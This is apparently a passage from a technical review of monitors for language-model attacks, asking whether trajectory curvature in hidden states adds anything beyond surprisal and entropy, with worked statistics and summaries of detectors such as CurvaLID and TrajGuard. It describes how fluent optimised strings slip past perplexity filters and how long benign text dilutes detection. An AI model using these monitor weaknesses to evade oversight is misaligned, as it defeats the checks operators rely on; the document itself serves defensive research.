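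Long conversations also make monitors that rely on fixed directions in the hidden states less reliable. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a role play in which the model makes claims about the power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about the conversation's subject as more factual than true ones, while its scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. The conversation had this effect even though another model had written it.

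A curvature monitor would avoid that failure because it compares each step with the one before and doesn't need a fixed direction for truth. But the grid results also suggest that the normal range of angles shifts as context accumulates, so a threshold chosen on opening messages may be wrong by the fortieth turn.

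## Interventions on curvature and its link to uncertainty

Curvature and prediction might vary together simply because both depend on the text. King and colleagues first measured how closely they are related at individual tokens, then altered the hidden states directly to see whether the prediction changed. Their measure of the model's uncertainty is next-token entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

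where $P_i$ is the probability the model gives to the $i$-th token in its vocabulary. If the model considers eight tokens equally likely and rules out the rest, the entropy is 3 bits. If it is certain of the next token, the entropy is zero.

### Recent curvature and next-token entropy

The researchers ran GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B on the LAMBADA story passages and on 5,815 shorter sentences. At each token after the sixth, they compared the average of the three most recent angles with the entropy of the model's next prediction. They fitted a regression line to nine tenths of the tokens, used it to predict entropy for the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted each tenth once.

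Entropy tended to be higher after sharper bends, most clearly in the middle layers, where the path is straightest on average. But the correlation between predicted and actual entropy peaked at only about 0.15, so curvature accounts for roughly 2 per cent of the variation. That correlation is even weaker than the sentence-level one between curvature and surprisal in GPT-2 XL. At the straightest layers, curvature predicted entropy better than the lengths of the hidden states or of the steps between them.

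Word frequency alone could produce such a correlation. For example, "the" is very common and many different nouns can follow it, so a token's frequency helps predict the entropy of the next prediction. King and colleagues estimated frequencies from 1,000 short texts that each model generated, then compared a regression on frequency alone with one on frequency and curvature. They show the difference only in graphs. Frequency is also a narrow control, because punctuation could account for some of the link with entropy. Curvature and surprisal both change in regular ways around the ends of sentences.

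In Pythia, the link between curvature and entropy appears early in training. Curvature predicted entropy poorly in checkpoints from the first 0.07 per cent of training (up to about step 100 of 143,000). By 0.7 per cent (about step 1,000), it predicted entropy much better, and curvature had fallen in the early and middle layers. Much else changes in Pythia models at this stage, including the emergence of the very long first-token vectors, so the timing is weak evidence that either curvature or entropy depends on the other.

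Curvature would be worth measuring only if it added information that the model's output lacks. The output already gives the exact entropy, so a weak proxy for entropy is of little use to a monitor. Perplexity filters, which flag improbable text, also use this output.

### Moving one hidden state

To test for a causal link, King and colleagues kept the text fixed and moved a single hidden state. They used layer 21 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and layer 11 of 32 in Pythia-2.8B. The experiment works as follows:

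1. Run the model on a passage and stop at the chosen layer.
2. Move one token's hidden state by 0.2 times the length of the step to the next token.
3. Recalculate the curvature up to that token.
4. Let the model finish its computation from the altered state, with all other states unchanged, and recalculate the entropy.
5. Repeat with 300 different directions and correlate the changes in curvature with the changes in entropy.

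They averaged these correlations over many tokens and compared five sets of directions:

| Directions allowed | Reliable link between curvature and entropy? |
|---|---|
| Any direction in the full space | No |
| Directions in a random plane | No |
| The plane in which hidden states vary most across the data | No |
| The plane in which this text's own steps vary most | Yes |
| The plane of the two most recent steps | Yes, the strongest |

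In the last two cases, moves that bent the path more tended to raise the entropy. The moves in the middle layers also left the model's ranking of possible next tokens largely intact, so they mostly changed its confidence. In Pythia's late layers, however, more bending went with lower entropy for moves in the plane of the last two steps. These moves also scrambled the ranking, and King and colleagues regard that result as general disruption.

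A bend in the path needn't affect the model's prediction. Suppose a path has equal steps and turns of 110 degrees, and something moves one hidden state by a full step length, at right angles to all the steps around it. The three angles that involve this state become 104, 132 and 104 degrees, so their average rises to 113. If the model doesn't use that direction, its prediction stays the same. A monitor that measures only the resulting path can't distinguish this bend from one that raises the model's uncertainty.

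However, the failure to find a link in the other directions is less informative than it looks. When the current state is moved, the latest angle changes almost entirely because of the part of the move in the plane of the last two steps. In GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions, typically only a fortieth of a random move's length lies along the one direction that bends the path. With equal steps, a random move varies the latest angle by about 0.3 degrees, compared with up to 11.5 degrees for a move within the plane. The rest of the move can also change the entropy, which hides any effect of the bending. If entropy were equally sensitive to every direction, an average correlation of 0.3 within the plane would shrink to about 0.01 in the full space. King and colleagues weight the moves so that the curvature changes are of similar size in all five cases, but this doesn't remove the other influences on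 entropy. One would therefore expect to find no link in the other directions even if bending always had the same effect.

The positive result is more informative. If bending had no connection with entropy, the correlations within the plane would average zero. Because the text stays fixed, word frequency and punctuation can't explain the correlations. The experiment shows that some changes to the hidden state both bend the path and make the model less certain.

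The intervention doesn't establish that the bending itself raises the entropy. Sharpening the last turn also brings the current state closer to the state two tokens back. On a path with equal steps and turns of 110 degrees, the largest possible bend reduces the distance between those two states from 1.15 steps to about 1. The earlier state was used to predict a different word, so mixing some of it into the current one might make the prediction less certain even if the model never extrapolates a path. One could test this by moving the current state the same distance towards a state ten tokens back, which would bend the path much less. If the entropy rose just as much, curvature would not be the cause. King and colleagues don't report such a test.

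### Training with a curvature penalty

King and colleagues also trained a small 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on 100 million tokens of books and Wikipedia. In one version they added a penalty proportional to the average angle in layers 7 and 8, and in another they rewarded larger angles. They trained three copies of each version and three of an ordinary model for comparison. The penalty straightened the paths in the middle layers and the reward made them more curved, while the loss on new text stayed about the same.

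The straightened models had slightly lower entropy on all three test datasets, and the bent models had higher entropy on two of the three. The comparison used only sentences that the penalty had straightened and the reward had bent, so it doesn't measure the effect on text in general. Applying the penalty in other layers consistently made predictions worse.

Lower entropy at the same loss isn't necessarily an improvement. If a model's probabilities are accurate, its average loss equals its average entropy. A model whose entropy falls while its loss stays the same has become more confident without predicting better. This would help a model that was underconfident and harm one that wasn't. King and colleagues leave open whether calibration improves.

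Within the range the experiment covered, the network could reach a similar loss with straight or bent paths. This is evidence against a strong form of the straightening hypothesis, because if prediction depended on straight paths, the models trained to have bent paths should have predicted worse.

### Straightness as a fine-tuning objective

Larger models show the same freedom. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, propose that an error-free text follows a path that is straight over short distances, and that departures from the line are noise. Their method picks three tokens at random, in order, with last-layer hidden states $h_s$, $h_r$ and $h_t$. It then adds a small multiple of

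$$L = 1 - \cos(h_t - h_r,\; h_r - h_s)$$

to the usual training loss. The tokens needn't be adjacent, so this loss measures bending over longer stretches than the token-to-token angle.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to turn English descriptions into regular expressions. $L$ was about 1.4 (an angle of about 114 degrees) after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.6 (about 66 degrees) with a fairly strong penalty. The next-token loss didn't change. The unpenalised value is closer to the 1.5 expected for unrelated points than to the 1 expected for a random walk, although Huang and colleagues compare the path to Brownian motion.

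The straighter models were also more accurate. On this task, training on a sixteenth of the examples for sixteen times as many passes matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on the full set. Accuracy also improved on five other datasets. But penalising the angle between consecutive steps, as King and colleagues do, performed worst of the four types of objective that Huang and colleagues compared. The benefits of their method are therefore poor evidence that low token-to-token curvature is useful.

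Yuan (2026), in *Semantic Step Prediction*, tested the random-token objective on a small mathematics model. After training with this objective, the model answered 66.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 73.0 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 68.8 per cent with no fine-tuning. This may not be a fair test, because Yuan gave the penalty a weight of 1, while the best weight Huang and colleagues found for the same problems, with a different model, was 0.005.

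Yuan then applied the penalty only to the hidden states at the boundaries between steps of reasoning. The typical angle from one reasoning step to the next fell from about 107 degrees after ordinary fine-tuning to about 10 with the penalty, but each model solved 963 of the 1,319 problems. Smoothness was also a poor detector of solutions with mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.51 in the original model and 0.56 in the straightened one.

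A path can be too straight to be useful. If every last-layer state lay on one line, a single number would determine each prediction, which is too little to choose freely among thousands of words. In *ControlJEPA*, Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026) derive a bound based on this idea and penalise the distance from a line without forcing it to zero. They report accuracies about 6 and 4 points higher than Huang and colleagues' method on two benchmarks. A setting that forced the path close to the line cut accuracy to 28.7 per cent, compared with 86.8 per cent for a looser one. Their theoretical guarantees apply only to paths from the training data, so an off-distribution input might stay within the permitted region.

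### Extrapolation error and reading times

A path measure could still be useful if it carried information that surprisal lacks. Barenholtz tests this using how long people take to read each word. Barenholtz starts with a statistical model that accounts for word length, position, frequency and the reading time of the previous word, then adds surprisal and finally extrapolation error, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to judge whether each addition improves the fit enough to justify an extra predictor.

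One dataset has 95,173 reading times from more than 2,000 people, for 24 sentences that invite a wrong first interpretation, such as the one about the horse and the barn. With the smallest GPT-2, extrapolation error improved the fit to these times by 10.7 AIC points, while surprisal didn't improve it. The gain from extrapolation error was 13.1 points with GPT-2 Large but only 1.6 with GPT-2 Medium. It also varied erratically with the number of earlier words used for the extrapolation. In layer 6 of the smallest model, the gain was 10.7 points for three words, zero for five and 31.4 for seven. The effect shrinks when the analysis gives each sentence its own baseline, so other differences among the 24 sentences may explain some of it.

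The other dataset has 845,479 reading times from 181 people who read ordinary stories. On these, the smallest GPT-2 gives a gain of only 2.5 points. Barenholtz also uses a stricter criterion, BIC, for the garden-path sentences. Applying BIC to the stories turns the 2.5-point gain into a loss of about 9 points. The gains with Pythia-160M (67.0) and Pythia-410M (13.3) are large enough to remain positive under BIC.

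Barenholtz controlled for step length to separate the effects of distance and direction. In GPT-2, longer steps were associated with faster reading and larger extrapolation errors with slower reading, which suggests that direction has a separate effect. In Pythia, both were associated with slower reading. The strongest evidence that extrapolation error helps predict reading time beyond surprisal therefore comes from models in which its effect is harder to separate from that of distance.

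Many of the words with low surprisal and high extrapolation error were routine connectives such as "and", "as" and "that", which often begin a new part of a sentence. The path measure carries information here that surprisal doesn't, but that information would be useless as a warning. These results also concern extrapolation error, and Barenholtz doesn't test whether the angle alone improves predictions of reading times.

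### Layer paths and wrong answers

Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, use a layer trajectory to predict whether a model's answer is wrong. They tested nine instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on five sets of 10,000 multiple-choice questions. At the last token of each prompt, they recorded the update from every feed-forward network and calculated eleven features of the path the updates form. These include the size of each update, the angle between successive updates and how directly the path reaches its end. A simple probe, trained on examples with known errors, combined these features with the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer.

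The baseline was that probability alone. Eusebi and colleagues ranked the questions by confidence, calculated the error rate among the most confident answers at every cut-off, and averaged the results. The probe beat the baseline in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset, and a version using only the path features did so in 35. For Llama-3.2-3B on general-knowledge questions, the average error rate fell from 50.5 to 28.7 per cent. For Qwen2.5-14B on the same questions, where the baseline already worked well, it fell only from 11.1 to 10.9 per cent.

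These results show that the path through the layers contains information about errors that a single output probability doesn't. But unlike the baseline, the probe is trained on labelled errors. A fairer comparison would use the same labels to train another classifier on the probabilities of all four answers. Eusebi and colleagues did train a larger probe on the full hidden states. The path probe matched or beat it in 24 of the 45 cases, but the full states were much better in some others. For Llama-3.1-8B on a test of document summaries, the average error rate was 13.0 per cent with the full states and 21.1 per cent with the path features.

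The study doesn't test the angle on its own, so bending may have contributed little. For Qwen2.5-14B on the summaries, successive updates near the output that pointed in similar directions unexpectedly made the probe more likely to predict an error. A detector that flagged only sharp turns would miss this pattern. In preliminary tests on a dataset left out of training, the probe beat the baseline only for some combinations of model and dataset.

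## How strong an alarm these effects would give

The effect sizes measured in language models so far come from comparing one kind of harmless text with another. They still indicate how well a monitor would work if attacks changed curvature by similar amounts.

### From effect size to false alarms

Suppose that curvature scores follow a bell curve both for normal inputs and for anomalies, with equal spread, and that the anomalies' average is $d$ standard deviations higher. If we draw one input of each kind, the difference between their scores has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The anomaly therefore scores higher with probability

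$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the normal average, so the monitor catches a share $\Phi(d - 2.33)$ of the anomalies.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common anomalies are. If they make up a fraction $p$ of all inputs, it is

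$$\frac{p \times \text{share caught}}{p \times \text{share caught} + (1-p) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

The table assumes that one input in 1,000 is anomalous and that the monitor flags 1 per cent of normal inputs.

| Effect size $d$ | Where it comes from | AUROC | Anomalies caught | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Early and late grid walks, angle | 0.70 | 6% | 0.6% |
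| 1.39 | The same walks, Menger curvature | 0.84 | 17% | 1.7% |
| 2.18 | First and later few-shot questions | 0.94 | 44% | 4.2% |
| 3.29 | Hypothetical | 0.99 | 83% | 7.7% |

With a $d$ of 0.75, a monitor on a service that receives a million requests, 1,000 of them anomalous, would catch about 58 anomalies and raise 9,990 false alarms. Even if the monitor caught every anomaly, only 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct, so it needs a lower false-positive rate. To catch half the anomalies and have half its alarms be correct, it could flag only about one normal input in 2,000, which requires a $d$ of 3.29 (last row).

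The row for few-shot questions also shows the risk of false alarms, because both groups in it are harmless. A threshold that flagged 1 per cent of first questions would flag 44 per cent of the later ones.

A larger share of alarms is correct when attacks are more common. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) assembled a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2 per cent were attacks. They chose that share to resemble the rate of toxic and unsafe inputs in real logs. At that rate, a fifth of the alarms would be correct with a $d$ of 0.75.

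A weak score might also save money if it were used to select which inputs a slower and better classifier checks. With a $d$ of 0.75, however, passing on 95 per cent of the anomalies means also passing on 81 per cent of the normal inputs, so the classifier would do almost as much work as if it checked every input.

### When the scores don't follow equal bell curves

The assumption that normal and anomalous scores have equal spread matters a great deal at low false-positive rates. With an AUROC of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the monitor catches 28 per cent of anomalies if their scores vary twice as much as the normal ones, but only 0.03 per cent if they vary half as much.

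Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found large errors of this kind in real detectors. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals on four chat models and twelve families of jailbreak. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt with stored harmless and harmful examples at each layer. Its AUROC in Llama-2 was 0.94 on a family of attacks that end in an optimised string of characters. The formula predicts that it would catch about 72 per cent of these attacks at a 5 per cent false-positive rate, but it caught 11 per cent. It caught all of them when the false-positive rate was raised slightly, from 5.4 to 7.6 per cent. The scores of the attacks it had missed must therefore be bunched just below the original threshold.

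Average AUROCs reached 0.96, but at a 1 per cent false-positive rate none of the four internal detectors caught more than 42 per cent of attacks on average across the families. The detection rates in the table above could be similarly optimistic.

The false-positive rate may also be wrong. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts from a curated set of instructions to choose thresholds that should flag 5 per cent of normal prompts. On prompts from real users, MTK flagged between 12 and 27 per cent, depending on the model. A 1 per cent threshold would be even less certain, since it would depend on the two highest of the 200 scores.

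### If curvature only reflects surprisal

An anomaly might bend the path only because its words are improbable. Measure surprisal $S$ and curvature $C$ in standard deviations from their normal averages, and let $r$ be their correlation. If the relationship is linear and also holds for anomalies, then

$$C = rS + \text{unrelated variation}$$

so a shift of one standard deviation in surprisal moves average curvature by only $r$. With the correlation of about 0.2 that Hosseini and Fedorenko found between sentences, curvature has an effect size of 0.2 and an AUROC of 0.56. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate it catches 1.7 per cent of the anomalies, barely more than the share of normal inputs that it flags. Surprisal has an AUROC of 0.76 on the same anomalies and catches 9 per cent.

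Stranger text would make curvature a better detector, but it would improve surprisal more. For curvature to reach a $d$ of 0.75, surprisal would have to shift by 3.75 standard deviations, and a surprisal monitor would then catch 92 per cent of the anomalies by itself. Combining the two scores would not help either, because in this scenario two inputs with equal surprisal have the same expected curvature whether or not one of them is an attack.

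Curvature's correlation with the model's own surprisal could be higher or lower than 0.2, but unless it is close to 1, curvature is a much weaker signal of these anomalies than surprisal.

### A short passage in a long document

The planted instruction from the earlier example raises 20 angles by 10 degrees each, which would increase the average angle in a 2,000-token document by only 0.1 degree.

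Three-angle windows avoid this dilution, but the document contains 1,996 of them, counting overlaps. If each has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, a normal document produces about 20 false alarms.

To see which window length works best, suppose that individual angles are independent and have a standard deviation of 15 degrees. The average over a sentence with about a dozen angles would then have a standard deviation of 4 or 5 degrees, roughly as in layer 20 of GPT-2 XL. Suppose also that windows don't overlap and that one window lines up with the passage as well as its length allows. The threshold in each row is set so that 1 per cent of normal documents raise at least one alarm.

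| Angles per window | Windows per document | Threshold, in standard deviations | Chance that the passage raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 666 | 4.17 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 100 | 3.72 | 23% |
| 100 | 20 | 3.29 | 2.5% |
| 1,998 | 1 | 2.33 | 2.1% |

Averaging over 20 angles helps because random variation partly cancels while the 10-degree rise remains. A window longer than the off-distribution passage also averages in normal text, which shrinks the rise. The best window is therefore about as long as the passage, but the developer doesn't know that length and the attacker can change it.

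The 23 per cent is optimistic because neighbouring angles are not independent. They share a step of the path, and He and colleagues found that curvature follows a regular pattern around the ends of sentences. A table or a list might also raise many angles in a row. If each angle had a correlation of 0.5 with the next, fading by half at every further token, the averages of 20 angles would vary about 1.7 times as much. The chance of catching the passage would fall from 23 to about 3 per cent. If the developer kept the threshold calculated for independent angles, nearly three quarters of normal documents would raise a false alarm. (Negative correlations would have the opposite effect and make averaging work better.)

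A developer can avoid assuming that window scores are independent by recording the highest score in each of many normal documents and setting the threshold from those maximum scores. This corrects the false-positive rate but doesn't recover the lost detections.

Dilution also affects classifiers that don't average angles. *LongGuard* (2026), a study of models trained to recognise unsafe content, reports that adding harmless text reduced the share of unsafe prompts they caught from 74 per cent, when at least half the text was unsafe, to 32 per cent, when less than 0.5 per cent was. Repeating the unsafe passage instead to fill the same length prevented much of the loss, so length alone doesn't explain it.

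### Perplexity filters

The obvious alternative to curvature is a filter that uses the model's own token probabilities. *Perplexity* is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so a text whose tokens average 3 bits has a perplexity of 8. Such filters became popular in 2023, after Zou and colleagues showed that software could find strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. Most of the strings were gibberish, which has high perplexity.

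Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter with its threshold set at the highest perplexity of any harmful request without an added string. The filter caught practically every attack, whether it measured perplexity over the whole prompt or over windows of ten tokens. But it also flagged 6 per cent of ordinary instructions using whole prompts and 9 per cent using windows, which they considered too many.

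They then had the attack software look for strings that also had low perplexity. Nearly all of these got past the whole-prompt filter and about a fifth got past the windowed one, although they were hardly more effective than asking without a string. Later software got better at producing fluent attacks, and people can write fluent jailbreaks without any software. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, although 346 of them were successful jailbreaks. In Google's tests of prompt injection, reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked extremely well on unreadable attacks and poorly on readable ones. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, so they may cause false alarms.

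A perplexity filter can work well on gibberish even when its average across attack types is poor. In the comparison by Tehabsim and colleagues, a windowed filter had an average AUROC of only 0.57 on Llama-2. The formula would predict a detection rate of about 2 per cent at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, but the actual average was 17 per cent because the filter caught every attack in the family that MTK mostly missed. Curvature could also be useful for one kind of attack despite a poor average, but it would need to catch attacks that perplexity misses.

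Token probabilities can also reveal more than perplexity does. Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected 1,012 attacks with optimised endings and 1,012 harmless prompts, choosing the harmless ones to have similar perplexity to the more fluent attacks. Perplexity over the whole prompt was useless by design, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51. They therefore kept a running total of how far next-token entropy $H_t$ exceeds its usual level:

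$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

where $Z_t$ is the entropy at token $t$ after subtracting its median over the service's fixed instructions and dividing by its typical variation there. The total stays near zero while high and low values balance, but climbs if the entropy remains high. This avoids having to choose a window length.

On LLaMA-2-7B, the running total had an AUROC of 0.88 with entropy and 0.92 with surprisal, while flagging the single most surprising token gave 0.78. How the values were combined mattered more than the choice between entropy and surprisal. A monitor could apply the same running total to angles, so a fair comparison of curvature with surprisal would have to use it for both. When the entropy version screened prompts before a slower classifier, the classifier could skip 42 per cent of them with no loss in F1, a score that balances missed attacks against false alarms.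 The method is limited by the strong dependence between successive tokens, and the tests didn't include instructions injected through retrieved documents.

### Entropy in the middle layers

Curvature might still have an advantage because it uses the middle layers, where the model may hold information that its final prediction lacks. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) looked for such information without measuring the shape of the path. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final prediction step to hidden states from earlier layers, to compute a next-token entropy for every token at each of eight layers.

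Their most successful measure is *monotonicity*, the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. They determined that direction from separate data, and it is downward in Llama and Qwen but upward in Gemma. They also used Kendall's $\tau$, which measures whether entropy tends to rise or fall over the prompt by comparing all pairs of tokens. The table gives average AUROCs for three sets of harmful prompts, each compared with two sets of harmless ones. The first two rows use a layer about 69 per cent of the way through each model.

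| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Average entropy at the last layer tested | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the change in entropy over a prompt carries more information than its overall level. The last row, from their appendix, weakens that conclusion for Llama and Qwen, where a plain average near the output does almost as well as the change. They leave comparisons with perplexity and prompt length to future work.

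The results were much worse with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as one asking how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The average AUROC for monotonicity fell to 0.35 in Llama and Qwen, and to 0.44 in Gemma, so the score tended to rank these harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones.

Another of their measures, the average change in slope along the sequence of entropies, sounds like curvature but doesn't capture bends in the middle of the prompt. When we add up the changes in slope, all the slopes cancel except the first and last, so the average depends only on the two ends of the prompt and its length. The measure's AUROC was 0.93 in Qwen, 0.69 in Llama and 0.54 in Gemma.

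### What curvature would have to add

To justify a curvature monitor, a developer would have to show that it catches attacks that surprisal and entropy miss. The developer would first build the best monitor possible from token probabilities, including windows and running totals, and then add curvature. King and colleagues made a similar comparison when they predicted entropy from word frequency with and without curvature. Both versions of the monitor would need thresholds that give the same false-positive rate on real traffic, and the test should include kinds of attack that the developer didn't use to build either version.

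The size of the possible gain depends on how the scores overlap. Let $d_S$ and $d_C$ be the effect sizes of surprisal and curvature, and $\rho$ their correlation within each group. If both scores follow bell curves with the same spread and correlation in the two groups, the best weighted sum has an effect size of

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{d_S^2 + d_C^2 - 2\rho\, d_S d_C}{1-\rho^2}}$$

If attacks bend the path only through surprisal, as when $d_S = 1$, $d_C = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the combined effect size is exactly 1 and curvature adds nothing. If attacks instead gave curvature an effect size of 0.75, the combined effect size would be 1.15. The AUROC would rise from 0.76 to 0.79, and detection at a 1 per cent false-positive rate from 9 to 12 per cent.

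A low correlation with surprisal isn't enough to make a measure useful to a monitor. The extrapolation error that Barenholtz measured, for example, would help only if attacks shifted it.

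## Detectors built on path shape

No published detector appears to use token-trajectory curvature in the protected model as an anomaly score for jailbreaks, injected instructions or foreign text. The closest detectors measure angles in a separate network, distances from stored examples, or movement along a direction learned from labelled data, although their descriptions often use words such as "curvature" and "trajectory". Their results are only indirect evidence of how well a curvature monitor would work, but they indicate which properties of a path help separate attacks from normal inputs.

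### An angle between word vectors

Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, describe a filter that checks a prompt before it reaches the protected model and never uses that model's hidden states. A separate language model (usually RoBERTa) turns each word into a vector. A small convolutional network then mixes each vector with its neighbours, in two successive layers. For two successive vectors $u$ and $v$ in either layer, with an angle $\theta$ between them, the curvature measure is

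$$\text{TextCurv} = \frac{\theta}{\frac{1}{|u|} + \frac{1}{|v|}}$$

TextCurv measures the angle between two word vectors, whereas the curvature of a token trajectory is the angle between two successive steps. Either can be zero when the other is not. The points (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1) lie on a straight line, so the trajectory has zero curvature, but the angles between successive vectors are 18 and 8 degrees. A path that jumps back and forth between (1, 0) and (2, 0) reverses direction at every point, but its vectors are parallel, so its TextCurv is zero.

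TextCurv also depends on the lengths of the vectors. If both vectors become 30 per cent longer and the angle between them stays the same, TextCurv rises by 30 per cent. Yung and colleagues chose this weighting because longer word vectors tend to carry more meaning.

They trained the convolutional network only on harmless prompts, to identify which of four datasets (Orca, MMLU, AlpacaEval or TruthfulQA) each prompt came from. Inside the trained network, average TextCurv was 33 to 46 per cent higher for attacks than for harmless prompts, depending on which of five sources of word vectors they used. In the raw word vectors, before the network had processed them, the averages were 4.91 for harmless prompts and 5.42 for attacks, a difference of about 10 per cent (the paper gives 13). Most of the difference therefore arises inside the network, which was trained to tell datasets apart.

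Some of it may also come from vector length, since the averages don't separate length from angle. Prompt length is another possible source, because the method pads all prompts to the same number of words. Deep inside the padding, successive vectors are identical, so the angle between them is zero. If the averages include those positions, longer prompts will have higher TextCurv.

CurvaLID's second measure is *local intrinsic dimensionality*, which estimates how many dimensions the data fill around a given point. The method represents the whole prompt as one vector, taken from a later layer of the convolutional network, and finds its nearest neighbours among other prompts. If $\bar r$ is the average distance to these neighbours and $r_k$ is the distance to the furthest of them, the estimate in the paper's pseudocode is

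$$\text{LID} = \frac{\bar r}{r_k - \bar r}$$

If the neighbours fill a ball evenly, the formula gives the ball's number of dimensions. In three dimensions, most of the volume is near the surface and the average distance from the centre is three quarters of the radius, so the formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. In 19 dimensions, the average distance is 95 per cent of the radius, so the formula gives 0.95/0.05 = 19.

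A prompt far from all others also gets a high value. If its neighbours all belong to one distant cluster, at an average distance of 20 and a maximum of 21, the estimate is 20 regardless of the cluster's dimension. The average estimate was 3.5 for harmless prompts and 19.5 for attacks, so this measure may mainly reflect how far attacks are from the harmless prompts the network trained on.

### Attacks or datasets

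A final classifier combines the local dimension with the average TextCurv from each convolutional layer. Yung and colleagues trained it on labelled examples and tested the method on 1,200 harmless prompts and 1,319 attacks. The classifier caught every attack and flagged 1.6 per cent of the harmless prompts, for an accuracy of 0.992. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 6 per cent of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

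Local dimension does more of the work than TextCurv. Accuracy was 0.958 with local dimension alone and about 0.78 with TextCurv alone. Adding TextCurv still removed about four fifths of the remaining errors, so it does contribute something. (One of the TextCurv results must contain a mistake. For the version that uses both layers, the paper gives accuracies of 0.960 on harmless prompts and 0.884 on attacks but 0.777 overall, which should lie between the two.)

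Yung and colleagues also replaced the final classifier with two standard outlier detectors that need no attack examples. Overall accuracy fell to about 0.91 with both. One caught 84 per cent of attacks and flagged 4.7 per cent of harmless prompts, while the other caught 90 per cent and flagged 9 per cent. These versions are closer to the proposed curvature monitor, which would also learn only from normal inputs, but they still rely on local dimension.

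The classifier may have learned to recognise the datasets instead of the attacks. Each attack type comes from its own source and has a distinctive subject or format. For example, 300 of the attacks come from MathAttack, a collection of school mathematics problems altered to make models answer wrongly. Yung and colleagues listed the words that most often appeared as nearest neighbours in each dataset, excluding very common ones. The MathAttack list included "apples", "money" and "sold", while the list for MMLU, one of the harmless collections, included "mortgage", "deed" and "statute". A classifier could separate these two sets by topic. Testing the classifier on the original, unaltered problems could rule this out, but they don't report such a test.

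Another 349 attacks are harmful requests followed by a single universal string of characters that the researchers generated by optimisation. A classifier trained on examples containing this string can recognise it in testing without learning features common to attacks in general.

In a separate experiment, CurvaLID reached an average accuracy of 0.994 on attacks in nine languages, including Chinese, Italian and Swahili. The harmless prompts in this test came from the same four English collections, so a filter that flagged every non-English prompt would have done just as well.

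Two other checks are more reassuring. When the researchers used GPT-4o to misspell a word in each sentence of the harmless prompts, accuracy stayed at 0.990. When they trained CurvaLID on two of the harmless collections and tested it on the other two, overall accuracy was 0.982. But the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.6 to 5.9 per cent, and was 8.1 per cent for TruthfulQA. CurvaLID's performance therefore depends partly on training on the same kind of harmless prompt.

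Length is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Yung and colleagues removed all harmless prompts shorter than the median of 106 characters, accuracy was 0.990. But this doesn't match the harmless prompts and the jailbreaks on length. Role-play jailbreaks often run to several paragraphs, so they could still be much longer than the remaining harmless prompts.

### Token paths scored by position

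Two detectors follow token trajectories in the protected model, but they score where the path goes rather than how much it curves. The first, in *Before the Last Token* (2026), addresses a weakness of probes that read only a prompt's final hidden state. These probes may miss signs of harmful intent that appear earlier in the prompt and fade by the last token.

The method reduces each hidden state in the user's message to 64 numbers and fits two statistical models of the resulting paths, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Both are *hidden Markov models*, which assume that a sequence switches between a few unobserved conditions, each producing points around its own centre. Here each model has two conditions. The score for a path $z_1, \dots, z_T$ is

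$$s = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_{1:T})\right]$$

A positive score means the harmful model fits the path better. The training data contain plainly harmful requests but no jailbreaks. At a threshold chosen on those data, the score caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that a final-token probe missed in a Llama model, 106 of 118 in Mistral and 310 of 328 in OLMo 3.

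These results are good evidence that token trajectories contain information that the final state lacks. But the score depends mostly on how close each point is to the four centres. The order of the points affects the score only through the probabilities of switching between conditions, so a path could zigzag sharply within the harmless region and still get a low score.

The second detector monitors the model's reply instead of the context. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, argue that a jailbreak prompt can hide its purpose, but the purpose becomes visible once the model starts to write harmful instructions. They found that hidden states at the end of a jailbreak prompt often overlapped with those of harmless prompts. As the reply continued, the hidden states drifted towards the region of harmful requests. Vicuna-7B crossed the threshold almost immediately, while Llama-2-7B took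 more than 37 tokens.

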